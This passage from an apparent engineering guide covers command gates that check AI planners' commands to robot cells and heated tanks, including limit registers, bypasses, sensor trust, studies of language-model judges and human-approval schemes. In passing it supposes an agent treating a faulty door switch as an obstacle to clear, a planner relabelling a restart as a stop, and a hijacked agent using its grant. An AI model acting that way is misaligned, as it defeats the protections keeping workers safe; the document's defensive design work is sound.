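Firmware causes a similar problem. When a plant upgrades ABB's robot software in the usual way, the safety configuration keeps its checksum and locks itself again. But ABB requires the plant to update and revalidate the configuration whenever it installs a new version of the safety controller's software. An operator can't tell from the unchanged checksum whether anyone has done that, so the record needs the firmware version as well.

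Old files are harder to catch because their signatures are genuine. If a technician restores a backup of version 6, its signature will be valid even though its limits no longer apply. ABB allows plants to restore a configuration from backup without validating it again, on the grounds that the file is identical. That is reasonable after a computer failure, but not if someone has changed the gripper since the backup. The gate should also check the version number against a separate list of current versions.

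A checksum may change for a harmless reason. A user in another forum thread, *Does rewriting the Safety of Safemove without applying any changes*, had heard from an ABB representative that the checksum includes the time of saving, but this is unconfirmed. A changed checksum is a reason to compare the two files before concluding that a limit has moved.

### How other industries register limits

Several industries already register limits of some kind, but what they register and who receives it vary widely.

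| Practice | What is in the register | Who holds or receives it | What follows a departure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot safety configuration | Zones, speeds, forces and tools | The robot's safety controller and its owner | The robot usually stops |
| US nuclear technical specifications | Safety limits, protective settings, minimum equipment and tests | The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), as part of the licence | Shutdown or a permitted remedial action, depending on the limit |
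| CANDU safe operating envelope | Limits and conditions from the plant's safety analysis | The operator, under its licence from the Canadian regulator | The operator restores the condition or takes a prescribed action |
| Vehicle operational design domain | Roads, speeds, weather and other driving conditions | The authority that issues the permit | The vehicle should leave autonomous operation safely; the authority can act against the permit |
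| Drone flight volume | A block of airspace with start and end times | A traffic service supplier, with a reference in a shared directory | Suppliers for nearby flights receive a notification |

A robot's owner keeps its configuration, and people on site handle recovery from a breach. After an ABB robot stops for excessive speed in automatic mode, an operator can confirm the violation by pressing a button. If the robot has moved outside its permitted position, someone has to switch it to manual mode and move it back.

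**Nuclear technical specifications** are the strictest of these arrangements. Section 50.36 of the US nuclear regulations, reproduced in eCFR's *Technical specifications*, requires each reactor licence to include limits derived from the plant's safety analysis. The operator must also submit the reasons for the limits, but the reasons do not become part of the specifications. If a reactor exceeds a safety limit, the operator must shut it down, notify the NRC, and review and record the cause. It may not restart the reactor without the NRC's authorisation. Part 53, a newer set of licensing rules in the eCFR, also requires operating limits.

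The regulation separates safety limits from the settings of the automatic protection, which must act before the reactor exceeds a safety limit. The mixing tank's trip and safety limit have the same relationship. The regulation also defines "limiting conditions for operation", which specify the minimum equipment that has to work. If the plant no longer meets one, the operator must shut down the reactor or follow a remedial action that the specifications already permit. The robot cell's record could likewise include responses approved in advance for equipment failures, such as a failed door switch.

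For Canada's CANDU reactors, the standard CSA N290.15 covers the "safe operating envelope", a similar term for the limits and conditions that keep a plant within the assumptions of its safety analysis. Operators must be able to monitor and control the values concerned. The same requirement makes sense for the robot cell, because a gate cannot enforce a limit on a quantity that no sensor measures.

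**Vehicle permits** record where and when a system may drive. California, for example, requires a company that wants to deploy autonomous vehicles to identify their operational design domain (ODD) in its application to the Department of Motor Vehicles, and to certify that the vehicles cannot operate autonomously outside it. The authority can then hold the company to those limits, but the software in the vehicle has to detect rain or the edge of the permitted area. An ODD is also much less detailed than the robot cell's record, and a condition such as "daylight and dry roads" isn't enough to determine whether a particular steering command is safe.

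**Drone flight volumes** change from flight to flight. ASTM's *Standard Specification for UAS Traffic Management (UTM) UAS Service Supplier (USS) Interoperability* (2021) describes each flight as one or more blocks of airspace with start and end times. A service supplier manages the full plan. The shared directory holds only limited information, such as the approximate location and the supplier's contact details. Other suppliers request the rest when they need it.

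Each plan's version number changes whenever someone modifies the plan, so suppliers can tell whether they have the current version. A test report from InterUSS, a project that tests such systems, includes an attempt to register a flight that overlapped an existing one without supplying the existing flight's version number. The directory correctly refused the request. A command gate can likewise refuse a command that the planner prepared under an older version of the envelope.

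If a drone leaves its volume, or its position reports stop for too long, its plan becomes "Nonconforming". If this lasts beyond a set time, the plan becomes "Contingent" and cannot return to normal. The supplier adds the airspace where it now expects the drone to fly and notifies the suppliers of nearby flights. These steps don't stop the drone, and ASTM leaves avoiding an imminent collision to other systems. The register is therefore useful for coordination but could not replace the robot cell's safety controller.

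Regulators can check the supplier without inspecting every plan. In the US, the FAA's *USS NTAP Service Evaluation Matrix Template* requires suppliers to submit a report from an accepted test system if they detect conflicts and monitor flights. The drone rules are still developing, and ASTM is working on a revision that covers priority between flights and more flexibility about conflicts.

### The owner's register and public registers

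The robot cell mainly needs a register that its owner keeps, because the gate has to load the limits quickly and keep working if the internet connection fails. A public register could not provide that. Publishing the full record could also help an attacker by revealing which signals the gate depends on and how old those signals are allowed to be.

An outside register lets a regulator or an investigator check which limits an owner claimed to follow, without relying on the owner's files. The owner of a robot cell could get part of this benefit by depositing a hash of each approved version of the record with a third party. After an accident, an investigator could ask the owner for the record, calculate its hash and compare it with the deposited one. The owner could not change the record without detection, and the third party would not need to see the limits.

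RCAN, a small open project developing a communication protocol for robots, proposes that robots publish some of their limits themselves. Under RCAN's *Safety Conformance*, a program can request a "safety manifest" from a robot. The manifest lists the robot's top speed, emergency stop distance and safety hardware, and includes a declaration that its AI cannot override the safety rules. RCAN also plans for a registry to store the details of the safety hardware.

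The sample manifest shows the limits of self-declaration. It combines a top speed of 1.0 m/s with an emergency stop distance of 0.3 m. At that speed, the robot in the example cell travels 0.3 m before it stops, which leaves no margin for a person walking towards it. The sample also omits the tool, payload, evidence and approver, so a reader could not tell whether 0.3 m suits a particular robot. RCAN's *SIL / PLe Safety Integrity Declarations* warns that conforming to the protocol does not make a system safety-rated.

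The EU's AI Act requires some AI systems to be registered, but it doesn't require registration of limits of this kind. The Act treats an AI system as high-risk if it serves as a safety component in critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. Article 49, as adopted in 2024, requires these systems to be registered at national level, while systems for most other high-risk uses in the same annex are registered in an EU database. The 2026 Omnibus moved the start of the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026). The earlier date applies to critical infrastructure.

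Under the Act, providers submit information to the EU database such as the system's purpose, a short description of its inputs and logic, and its instructions for use. The database has no field for the speed limit or temperature range of one installation, and the Act has no separate list of fields for the national registers. Some limits might appear in the instructions for use, but the operator's detailed envelope would not be on file.

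The robot cell would normally fall outside the infrastructure category because ordinary factories are not on the list. An AI system that protects a water company's treatment tank could fall within it. Even then, registration would identify the system to the authorities but would not provide limits for the gate to enforce.

### A new gripper and a new model

Suppose the plant buys a heavier gripper for the robot cell. In the same month, the planner's supplier releases version 2.4. The two changes affect different parts of the record:

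| Entry | New gripper | New planner version |
|---|---|---|
| Tool and payload | Replace | Keep |
| Robot speed and separation distance | Lapse until a new stop test | Keep |
| Conveyor speed limit | Keep | Keep |
| Permitted commands | Recheck the gripper commands | Keep the list; check that the planner's requests still fit it |
| Robot configuration checksum | Replace | Keep |
| Scanner configuration checksum | Keep, if the field stays the same | Keep |
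| Planner test | Repeat the tasks that involve gripping | Lapse |
| Version and approval | Version 8 | Version 9 |

The old speed limit stops applying as soon as a technician mounts the gripper, even if the new record is still waiting for approval. The technician therefore first switches the cell to maintenance mode, in which the gate rejects every request from the planner.

In the stop test, the robot with the new gripper needs 0.5 s and 0.25 m to stop from 1.0 m/s, compared with 0.4 s and 0.2 m before. The separation distance rises from 1.3 m to 1.51 m. The cell has no room for a larger scanner field, so the engineer considers a lower speed. At 0.8 m/s with the same braking strength, the separation distance should be 1.24 m, which fits. A second stop test at 0.8 m/s must confirm this before anyone relies on it.

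The engineer then enters the new gripper and speed in the robot's safety configuration, which changes the configuration's checksum. A complete retest isn't always necessary. ABB lets plants divide a configuration into protected groups with their own checksums, and a group whose checksum has not changed does not need to be validated again. For a cell with several tools, ABB also considers it enough to test every zone with one tool and every tool in one zone. In the example, the technician still has to test the speed limit and the new gripper's dimensions and weight settings, because these have changed or depend on the gripper.

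The safety engineer reviews the results and signs version 8. The gate may accept the planner's commands again only when the new record is in place and both checksums match it. Otherwise the gate could apply the new limit of 0.8 m/s while the safety controller still permitted 1.0 m/s.

The model update needs no new stop test, because the speed limit and separation distance hold whatever the planner requests. Avoiding repeat tests is one of the main practical advantages of limits that do not depend on the model, since suppliers may update models far more often than plants replace grippers.

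The plant should still test whether planner 2.4 works with the gate. An engineer can disconnect the motors, run recent work orders through the new version and compare its requests with those of the old one, because a new version might use different command names or send speeds in millimetres per second. The engineer should also send the gate requests that it must refuse, such as a conveyor speed of 800 RPM or a command that isn't on the permitted list. These have to come from a test program, because the planner might not produce them.

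However, if the hazard analysis assumed something about the planner's behaviour, such as a maximum of ten movements a minute, the limits based on that assumption lapse when the model version changes. The engineer can avoid this by making the assumption a limit that the gate enforces.

The record is harder to keep accurate when the model runs on a supplier's servers, because the supplier may update the model without notice. The plant should ask for a fixed version and advance warning of changes. If the supplier can't offer this, the plant can repeat the planner test at regular intervals, but it should not count the planner's good behaviour as protection.

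It is better to introduce the gripper and the model separately. If the gate starts refusing many more requests after both changes, the engineer won't know whether the new model is making worse requests or is still planning for the old speed limit.

A written procedure keeps such changes from depending on one careful engineer. The US rule on process safety for highly hazardous chemicals, 29 CFR 1910.119, is a useful model even for a robot cell it doesn't cover. Before any change other than a like-for-like replacement, it requires the procedure to address the technical basis, the effect on safety, how long the change will last and who must authorise it. The new gripper is heavier than the old one, so it would not count as like-for-like.

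### Temporary bypasses

A bypass is a temporary change that disables or overrides a protection. Suppose the robot cell's door switch fails at 14:00 and a replacement will arrive by 18:00. A technician could keep the cell running by forcing the switch's signal to "closed", but the gate and the safety controller would then receive "closed" even when the door was open.

If the safety engineer allows production to continue, the bypass needs its own entry in the record, with the reason, the approver, the start and end times, and the measures that replace the missing protection. For this cell, a supervisor could check that nobody is inside, padlock the door and keep the key. The gate would reject all commands from the planner, because one of the signals the gate requires is no longer genuine. An operator would run the cell by hand at reduced speed.

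A bypass that the planner requests must not take effect automatically, because an agent trying to finish a work order could treat the faulty switch as another obstacle to clear.

The bypass should expire on its own. If nobody has restored the switch by 18:00, the cell stops, and a longer bypass needs a new approval. Automatic extensions could make a four-hour measure permanent. If the same protection repeatedly needs a bypass, the engineers should repair the equipment or redo the hazard analysis.

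To close the entry, the technician fits the new switch, removes the forced signal and checks that opening the door stops the robot while it is moving slowly. A second person checks the result and signs. If the technician made the bypass in the safety configuration, the configuration's checksum should also return to the approved value. A wire across the switch's terminals does not change the checksum, so someone also has to inspect the wiring.

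Routine tests can leave a protection switched off. ABB tells technicians to disable the SafeMove Assistant function during validation, and to disable collision detection as well when they test the force limits. In the manual's final step, they turn SafeMove Assistant back on, but the step does not mention collision detection. A plant that follows this procedure should record both as bypasses and keep the cell out of production until someone has closed both entries.

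## Establishing what state the machine is in

A gate can apply an interlock only if it can determine the machine's operating state. The robot cell's record lists the signals the gate requires, but a decision can also depend on conditions that no signal indicates.

| Item | Robot assembly cell | Heated mixing tank | Often has no sensor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mode | Selector switch | Recipe step in the PLC | A hand valve in the wrong position |
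| Process values | Conveyor speed; robot position and speed | Temperature; level; mixer speed | Weight in the gripper; what the liquid contains |
| Guards | Door switch; light curtain; scanner | Lid switch, if the tank has one | A missing fence panel |
| Stored energy | Air-pressure switch on the gripper's supply | Temperature probe | An arm that only its brakes hold up; heat left in the heating element |
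| Faults | Fault codes from the robot and safety controller | Broken-wire detection on the probe | A worn brake; a heater relay stuck on |
| People present | Light curtain; scanner | Usually nothing | Someone already inside the cell; someone working at the tank's outlet |
| Maintenance | Mode switch; contact on the power isolator | Contact on the power isolator | Work that exists only on a paper permit |

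Inexpensive hardware can close some of these gaps. A current sensor on the heater's supply reveals a stuck relay, because current keeps flowing after the PLC has switched the heater off. A contact on the isolator, the switch that technicians padlock before they start work, gives the gate a signal it can't get from a paper permit.

The safety controller has to work out other conditions from several signals. A light curtain detects a worker only while something breaks its beams. If the worker steps right through, the curtain is clear again with a person inside the cell. The controller should therefore store the interruption until someone presses a reset button outside the cell, where they can see all of it. "Nobody inside" then means the curtain is clear and someone has pressed the button since the last interruption.

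If neither approach works, engineers should set the limits for the worst case. The robot cell has no scale in its gripper, so its engineers calculate the robot's stopping distance for the heaviest permitted part.

### A plant with a false picture of its state

A plant can have plenty of instruments and still run on wrong information. On 23 March 2005, operators at BP's refinery in Texas City restarted a distillation tower 52 m tall and overfilled it with flammable liquid. The liquid escaped through a vent stack, and the vapour exploded at 13:20, killing 15 people and injuring 180. CSB's *Refinery Explosion and Fire* (2007), the report of the US Chemical Safety and Hazard Investigation Board, compares the level on the operators' display with the level investigators calculated afterwards:

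| Time | Display | Height this represented | Actual level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11:16 | 93% | 2.6 m | 20 m |
| 11:50 | 88% | 2.6 m | 30 m |
| 12:42 | 80% | 2.4 m | 43 m |
| 13:04 | 78% | 2.4 m | 48 m |

The level transmitter covered only 1.5 m near the bottom of the tower, so it could not have shown the true level even if it had worked perfectly. It was also calibrated for the wrong liquid density. This type of transmitter measures the buoyancy of a submerged body. Once the liquid covered that body completely, the reading fell as heating made the liquid less dense, even though the level was rising.

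The instruments that could have exposed the error had failed too. A separate high-level alarm was stuck, and the sight glass had been unreadable for several years. A flow meter showed about 4,100 barrels a day leaving the tower when there was probably no flow.

Even these faulty readings contradicted each other. About 20,000 barrels a day were entering the tower, so by the plant's own figures the tower was gaining nearly 16,000 barrels a day, or about 2,000 in three hours. Yet the displayed level fell during the same period. Inflow and outflow appeared on separate screens, and the control system didn't calculate the difference.

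A limit on the tower's level could have stopped the filling despite the faulty transmitter. One working alarm, set at 72%, remained active throughout, but operators routinely filled the tower above that level during startups, and the operating envelope set no upper limit on it. A gate with a registered limit of 72% would have blocked more feed, because the display still showed 78% sixteen minutes before the explosion.

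Some of the false information was on paper, which is why a gate should not accept a signed checklist as a measurement. A supervisor told technicians there was no time for more alarm checks, but initialled the startup procedure as if they had finished them. Nobody carried out the safety review that required nonessential people to leave the area. All 15 people who died were contractors in or near trailers, some as close as 37 m to the drum below the vent stack.

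No AI was involved in these events, and the CSB also blames cost cuts, fatigue and poor training. CSB's *The 20th Anniversary of the 2005 Fatal BP America Refinery Explosion* reports that one of the board's 26 recommendations remained open in 2025. In that recommendation, the board asked OSHA, the US workplace safety regulator, to require a safety review of organisational changes such as staff and budget cuts. Such changes matter for a gate because its readings depend on the people who maintain the sensors.

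### When a reading can be trusted

**Source.** The gate should read values directly from the PLC or safety controller, over a connection the planner cannot write to.

OPC UA, a common industrial communication protocol, attaches a status code to each value. "Good" means the system has detected no problem with the value. "Uncertain" can mean the value is the last usable one received before a connection failed. "Bad" means the value is unusable, for example because the sensor has failed. The gate should accept only good values unless the record specifies an exception.

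A value with a good code can still be wrong. A badly calibrated transmitter, for example, can send wrong values with good codes because nothing in the system has detected the error. OPC UA also has a "good" code for a value that someone has overridden by hand. If a technician forces the robot cell's door signal to "closed", that value could reach the gate as good. The gate should therefore read the whole code and refuse overridden values.

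OPC UA can supply two timestamps with a value, one from the source of the data and one from the server that passes it on. The server timestamp can be recent even if the measurement is old. The source timestamp normally marks the last change, so it can be old even though the value is current. For example, if a light curtain has been clear for an hour, its signal may carry an hour-old timestamp.

To make stale data detectable, the PLC increments a counter on every scan and sends it with the light-curtain signal. If the counter has not advanced for 50 ms, the signal is too old, whatever its timestamp. An advancing counter shows that the PLC and the connection are working, but it cannot reveal a sensor stuck at "clear".

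Many industrial sensors send a current between 4 and 20 mA. For the tank's level gauge, 4 mA means empty and 20 mA means full, so a current of zero indicates a broken wire. Software that converts zero to "0% full" could open the inlet valve on a full tank. When a reading is at the very top of a sensor's range, the true value may be far higher, as it was at Texas City.

The tank's liquid warms by no more than about 2 °C a minute, so a jump of 15 °C in one second points to a faulty probe. A reading that doesn't change can also indicate a fault. If the heater has run at full power for five minutes on a half-full tank, the reading should have risen by about 7 °C, allowing for the probe's 1.5-minute delay. If it hasn't risen at all, that suggests the signal is frozen or the heater has failed.

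**Agreement.** Suppose the engineers add a second temperature probe, and each probe has a tolerance of ±1 °C. If the readings differ by more than 2 °C, at least one probe is outside its tolerance. Two readings aren't enough to identify which probe is wrong, but with a third the gate can use the middle value.

The probes also have to be independent. Two probes in the same steel sleeve are both delayed by it, and if a technician calibrates both from the wrong sheet, their readings will agree but be wrong. A different kind of measurement gives a stronger check. For example, the rise in the tank's level should match the inflow minus the outflow shown by the flow meters.

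### Missing, old and contradictory values

If a required value is missing or too old, the gate should reject every command that depends on it, rather than substitute the last good value or a model's estimate. The robot cell's record is stricter and requires the gate to reject all commands, which is reasonable because the safety controller can stop the cell on its own.

The tank needs a more selective rule. If the temperature signal fails during heating, the gate should refuse "switch the heater on" but still allow "switch the heater off", which is permitted at any temperature. If it refused both, the planner could not correct its earlier command, and an operator or the separate switch would have to turn the heater off.

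When two values disagree, the gate can temporarily use the more dangerous one. If the probes read 70 and 78 °C, it should treat the liquid as 78 °C when it checks a heating command. For a product that must not freeze, the lower reading is more dangerous. The gate should also warn maintenance staff, because the probes can no longer be relied on to check each other.

The gate should not switch its permission on and off each time a signal drops out and returns. It can require several seconds of valid readings before it accepts commands again. If the signal protects people, a person should check the cell and do a manual reset. When the gate refuses a command, it should name the missing signal so that staff can repair it and the planner doesn't keep rewording the same request.

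### How well language models use the state

Once the gate has reliable values, something has to compare them with the rules. Taukoor and colleagues tested whether language models could do this. They wrote 15 pairs of cases in which the same command is safe in one state and unsafe in the other. The pairs came from a filling station, a mixing tank and a safety door. In 12 pairs, the two states differed in only one value, such as the tank's level.

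The test had 50 cases, 33 unsafe and 17 safe. Four open-weight models each judged every case with three inputs: the command alone, the command with the equipment's rules, and the command with the rules and the current state. The researchers asked each question five times and used the most frequent answer. A model got credit for a pair of cases only if it allowed the safe one and denied the unsafe one.

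| Judge | Pairs correct, text only | Pairs correct, with rules | Pairs correct, with rules and state | All cases correct, with rules and state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | 0 of 15 | 0 of 15 | **13 of 15** | 48 of 50 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 1 of 15 | 1 of 15 | **11 of 15** | 43 of 50 |
| Mistral 7B | 0 of 15 | 0 of 15 | **4 of 15** | 28 of 50 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1 of 15 | 0 of 15 | **0 of 15** | 34 of 50 |
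| Always deny | 0 of 15 | 0 of 15 | **0 of 15** | 33 of 50 |

Because 33 of the 50 cases are unsafe, a judge that denies every command is right 66% of the time. It solves no pairs, since every pair contains a command it should allow. When given the machine's state, Llama 3.1 8B was right in 68% of cases, but it denied the command in 94% of all cases and solved no pairs.

Ordinary accuracy also produced a misleading comparison between the two Mistral models. With text alone, the larger model denied every command and the smaller one allowed every command. Their accuracies were 66% and 34%, although neither distinguished safe states from unsafe ones. If most of the cases had been safe, the smaller model would have scored higher.

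The limit on text-only judges, described earlier, has a short proof. A judge that allows a command with probability *q* does so in both states, so it is right in the safe state with probability *q* and in the unsafe state with probability 1 − *q*. The expected number of correct answers is:

*q* + (1 − *q*) = 1

If the two answers are independent, the probability that both are right is *q*(1 − *q*), which is at most 25%, so a model can occasionally solve a pair by luck. In the three successes without state, the models' repeated answers to the same question disagreed. Adding the rules doesn't change the proof, because the rules are also the same in both cases.

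The researchers then swapped the two states in each pair to see whether the answers would follow. Both answers reversed correctly in 14, 11, 4 and 1 pairs, with the models in the same order as in the table. The models that did well were therefore responding to the values themselves, not just to the presence of extra text. The test can't show whether they applied the rules or matched familiar patterns.

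When given the rules but not the machine's state, Qwen gave no clear verdict in 37 of the 50 cases and Llama in 15. Some of their replies mentioned that machine values were missing, and some of those went on to assume values. The researchers asked only for "allow" or "deny", but they recommend that a real interface also offer "defer", which would pass the decision to a check that has the state.

General-purpose safety filters have the same gap. Llama Guard 3, a model that flags harmful text, flagged none of the 28 commands in the set whose safety depended on an interlock. Granite Guardian 3 flagged 12 of them, but also 26 of 49 harmless commands. Neither filter received the machine's state, so even a correct flag was not evidence that the filter had checked an interlock.

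Like the researchers' translation test, this one was small, written by the researchers themselves and run without equipment, so the scores are weak evidence of how a model would perform in a plant. The models had between 7 and 24 billion parameters, and much larger ones may use the state better. The state was also complete, current and clearly labelled. The study did not test old or noisy readings, which also occur in a plant.

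### A model or a rule program as the judge

Taukoor and colleagues also ran a conventional program that applied the rules directly. It judged all 50 cases correctly, including all 15 pairs, which was inevitable because the same rules had produced the answer key. The result confirms that the rules and state were sufficient to decide every case, but it is no evidence that the rules would keep a real machine safe.

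A rule program is still better for checking interlocks. It gives the same answer every time, runs in a small fraction of a second, and lets an engineer see which rule caused a refusal. Mistral Small 24B, the best of the four models, got two cases wrong. Its totals imply that it allowed one unsafe command and refused one safe one. There is little reason to accept such errors when a comparison like "level below 95%" can decide the case exactly.

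A model is more useful where no simple rule exists, for example to recognise a missing fence panel in a camera image. The gate can let such a model add refusals, but it should never let the model override a refusal from the rule program. A model error may then stop production unnecessarily, but it cannot bypass the interlocks.

### From written rules to run-time checks

A rule program can apply only the rules someone has put into it, but many safety rules exist only as sentences in manuals. In *LabGuard*, Yang, Ji and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to translate such sentences into rules a program can apply to laboratory robots. The model translates them before the robot starts, and no language model runs in the control loop.

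Take a rule that hydrochloric acid must not be mixed with sodium hypochlorite, or bleach. The translator turns it into a record with six fields:

- The type of rule is chemical incompatibility.
- The substances are hydrochloric acid and sodium hypochlorite.
- The actions it applies to are pouring, transferring and mixing.
- The condition is that the destination container must not already hold an incompatible substance.
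- The severity is high.
- The response is to block the action.

A conventional program checks that the record is complete and that the program recognises the substances in it, then converts the record into a monitor. Whenever the robot's controller proposes an action, the monitors for that kind of action compare it with the current state, including the contents, volume and temperature of each container. They can pass, change or block the action.

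To train and test the translator, the researchers collected 203 rules and expanded them to 812 examples by rewording. They then replayed 100 scenarios, 70 of them unsafe. Monitors from the best version of the translator caught 41 of the 70. Monitors built from correct, human-labelled rules caught 54, with four false alarms among the 30 safe scenarios. Better translation would therefore have caught at most 13 more. The other 16 unsafe scenarios needed kinds of monitor that did not exist yet, such as one that tracks heat from a reaction.

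In the paper's headline result, unsafe events fell from 39.5% with monitors from an untrained translator to 23.8% with monitors from the trained one. This doesn't measure the benefit of having a monitor over having none. In a separate pouring test, adding the full safety layer cut violations from 2.8 to 0.6 per attempt and raised the success rate from 10% to 40%. Much of that improvement came from limits on the robot's movement, which do not depend on translated rules.

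All the robot tests took place in simulation, where software can read the exact contents of each container. A real laboratory has no sensor that identifies the liquid in every beaker. It would have to rely on labels and records of earlier transfers, and one unrecorded transfer could make a correct rule produce the wrong result.

The translator reproduced the exact condition only 23.1% of the time for rules from sources outside its training data. An engineer therefore has to review each translated rule before anyone registers it. For example, a manual for the mixing tank might include the rule "do not heat when nearly empty". A model can suggest that this rule concerns the heater and the level gauge, but the 10% figure has to come from the hazard analysis.

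### Testing what the gate knows

Engineers can test the gate with the motors disconnected and water in the tank. They should start with paired states, using one pair for each interlock and changing only one value at a time. Values close to the limit are the most informative, since a gate that separates a level of 50% from 5% might still have its limit in the wrong place. The next step is to disturb the signals:

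| Test | Robot assembly cell | Heated mixing tank | Correct result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paired states | Request 100 RPM with the curtain clear, then blocked | Request "heater on" at 11% level, then at 9% | The gate allows the first request and refuses the second |
| Frozen signal | Hold the curtain signal at "clear" and stop its counter | Hold the temperature at 60 °C while the heater runs | The gate refuses once the counter or the expected temperature rise reveals the fault |
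| Delayed signal | Make the curtain signal 40 ms old, then 60 ms | Make the temperature slightly newer, then slightly older, than its maximum age | The gate allows the first request and refuses the second |
| Disconnected sensor | Unplug the door switch | Unplug the level gauge and request "open inlet valve" | The gate refuses and does not read the missing signal as "closed" or "empty" |
| Contradictory sensors | Set the door switch's two contacts to opposite states | Set the two probes 5 °C apart, one on each side of the heater's limit | The gate refuses and alerts maintenance staff |

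The engineers should score both halves of each pair together, as in the language-model study, because a gate that refuses everything would otherwise pass every fault test. They should also check the log to confirm that the gate refused for the right reason. The machine's state can change after a correct check, so these tests do not cover the moment when the command takes effect.

Where possible, the test should start at the sensor, because changing a number in the software leaves the sensor and wiring untested. At Texas City, technicians often tested the high-level alarm on the drum below the vent stack by pushing its float up with a rod. The alarm sounded in these tests, but the float was damaged and failed to trigger the alarm when the drum filled on the day of the accident. Raising the liquid level under controlled conditions would have been a better test.

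## Checking a command at the moment of release

A command gate should check slow-changing facts first and fast-changing ones last. The planner's permission to run the conveyor may stay the same for months, but a worker can reach into the light curtain at any moment. If the gate checked the curtain first and then waited for someone to approve the command, it would release the command based on an old reading.

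For a request to run the conveyor at 100 RPM, the checks come in this order:

| Check | What has to be true | Example of a failure |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Sender and authority | The cell's planner sent the request and may set this conveyor's speed | The tank's agent sent it |
| 2. Form | The request names a permitted command, a device, a number and a unit | "100" has no unit |
| 3. Registered limits | The speed is between 0 and 500 RPM | The request is for 800 RPM |
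| 4. Current state | The cell is in production mode, the curtain is clear and the signals are recent | A worker's arm blocks the curtain |
| 5. Age of the decision | The planner's input is less than 2 seconds old | The request spent a minute in a queue |
| 6. Release | The PLC's own check passes as the command takes effect | An operator paused the line after the gate's check |
| 7. Confirmed effect | The speed sensor soon reads about 100 RPM | The sensor still reads 0 |

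The form check should reject anything unfamiliar. *Execution-Time Validation of Context-Carrying Action Intents in Industrial Cyber-Physical Systems* (D'Agati, Tricomi and colleagues, 2026) describes an experimental gate that refuses any request with an unknown field. If a planner asked the robot to move and added "slow down if someone is near", a gate that ignored the addition would release the movement at full speed. If the gate changes a command itself, for example by reducing the speed, it has to run the checks again on the new command.

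The conditions for the state check should come from the registered envelope, because a planner can leave one out. D'Agati and colleagues tested requests that omitted the condition that the line be running. Their gate released these requests after every pause, but blocked them all once the operator's rules added the condition.

For the age check, each request carries a deadline *d*, counted from the decision. The planner and the gate may run on computers whose clocks differ, so the gate accepts a request only if:

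measured age ≤ *d* − ε

Here ε is the largest expected difference between the clocks. With a deadline of 2 seconds and clocks up to 0.05 seconds apart, the gate refuses anything that appears older than 1.95 seconds. In the robot cell, the engineers should start counting when the camera records the planner's input. If the planner then takes a second to compute its answer, that uses half of the 2 seconds.

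A recent decision can still be wrong, because an operator may pause the line a millisecond after it is made. In the same experiments, a gate that checked only the age of requests released every command that a pause had made obsolete. A very short time limit doesn't solve this, and the gate refused valid commands when the network delay exceeded the limit.

### Authority and human approval

The newest version of Morrison's Internet-Draft on command authority, written with C. Whiteside and published on 31 August 2026, sorts commands into three classes by their possible physical consequences. The draft is still an individual proposal, not an adopted standard.

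| Class | What it covers | What the command must carry | Approval by a named human | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Observe | Reading a value, if the plant applies the scheme to readings | Agent's identity; audit record | Optional | Read the tank's temperature |
| Adjust | A change within a safe range approved in advance | Also the person or organisation the agent acts for, and a grant | Recommended; the plant may require it | Raise the setpoint from 60 to 70 °C |
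| State-change | A change with consequences for safety or reliability | Also a valid approval of this exact action | Always required | Switch the robot cell from teaching to production |

The grant is a signed permission that names the agent, the equipment and the action. It has an expiry date, and the person who gave it can revoke it.

A command's class can depend on the situation. Changing the conveyor's speed from 80 to 100 RPM is an adjustment, but starting it after a jam may be a state-change because someone's hand could still be inside. The draft leaves the classification to the plant's hazard analysis and prohibits the gate from lowering a command's class to avoid an approval.

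*When Agents Control Robots* (Ranathunga, Fernando and Rea, 2026) proposes a gate that checks each command while the robot runs. The gate separately rates the risk from the tool the command uses, its parameters and the robot's surroundings, then applies the highest of the three ratings. A slow movement in an empty cell can go ahead, but the same movement near a person needs human approval. If nobody responds in time, the gate blocks the command.

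They also tested whether language models slow a robot down without such a rule. Two models controlled a real robot arm and were told to sweep it from left to right. The prompt either gave only this instruction, added that a fragile glass object lay below the arm's path, or added that a person stood 0.5 m from the base. Each model did ten runs in each condition.

Gemma 4 moved the arm at about 0.50 radians per second every time. Claude Sonnet 4.6 averaged 0.42 in the empty workspace, 0.17 when moving above the glass, and 0.21 near the person. Its speed near the person varied from 0.15 to 0.30 between runs with identical prompts. The test covered only one task, the models learned about the person from text, and newer models may respond better. But the variation is a good reason to have the gate set the speed limit. Ranathunga and colleagues have not yet built the software that would apply their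 ratings, so its effectiveness is unknown.

When a command needs human approval, Morrison's draft ties the approval to that one action. The approver signs a code calculated from the exact command, so an approval for 100 RPM cannot be used for 200 RPM. The approval expires and works only once. The gate has to keep its list of used approvals through a restart. Otherwise, a power cut would make them usable again. Each machine also needs a single gate for these commands, because two gates with separate lists could both accept the same approval.

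A signature doesn't prevent every mistake. The approver might sign a command that the screen misrepresents, so the display has to use the same data that the signature covers. An attacker who takes over an agent with a valid grant can do anything the grant allows without further approval. The complete scheme has no interoperable implementations yet, so the draft is more useful as a list of requirements than as evidence that they work in a plant.

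Approval also takes time. If an operator needs 30 seconds to approve a restart, the gate must check the state after the approval arrives, and the deadline must allow for the wait. It's often better to request a new decision from the planner once the operator is ready.

An approval should never override the registered limits. The draft's highest class includes changes that go outside the range protected by interlocks, so plant staff could read it as permission to exceed a limit if someone signs off. In the robot cell, the gate should reject a command for 800 RPM even if the plant manager has signed the request.

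### Why a stop bypasses the checks

Refusing a command when in doubt is sensible if the command starts or speeds up a machine, but dangerous if it stops one. The tank's gate already allows "switch the heater off" when the temperature signal is missing. It should also allow this command if the agent's permission expired a minute ago or the server that confirms permissions is down.

D'Agati and colleagues therefore give stops their own class. Their gate checks only that a stop request has the correct form, not the machine's state or the age of the decision, and the stop doesn't wait behind other commands. The operator's rules determine which commands are stops, so a planner cannot get a restart through by labelling it a stop.

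Under the robot cell's current record, the gate refuses every command when a required signal is missing, even one that sets the conveyor speed to 0. The engineers should correct the record by adding a separate stop command and exempting it from that rule.

Deciding which commands belong in this class requires a hazard analysis. For the tank, "heater off" belongs in it, but "mixer off" does not, because stopping the mixer can make the tank less safe.

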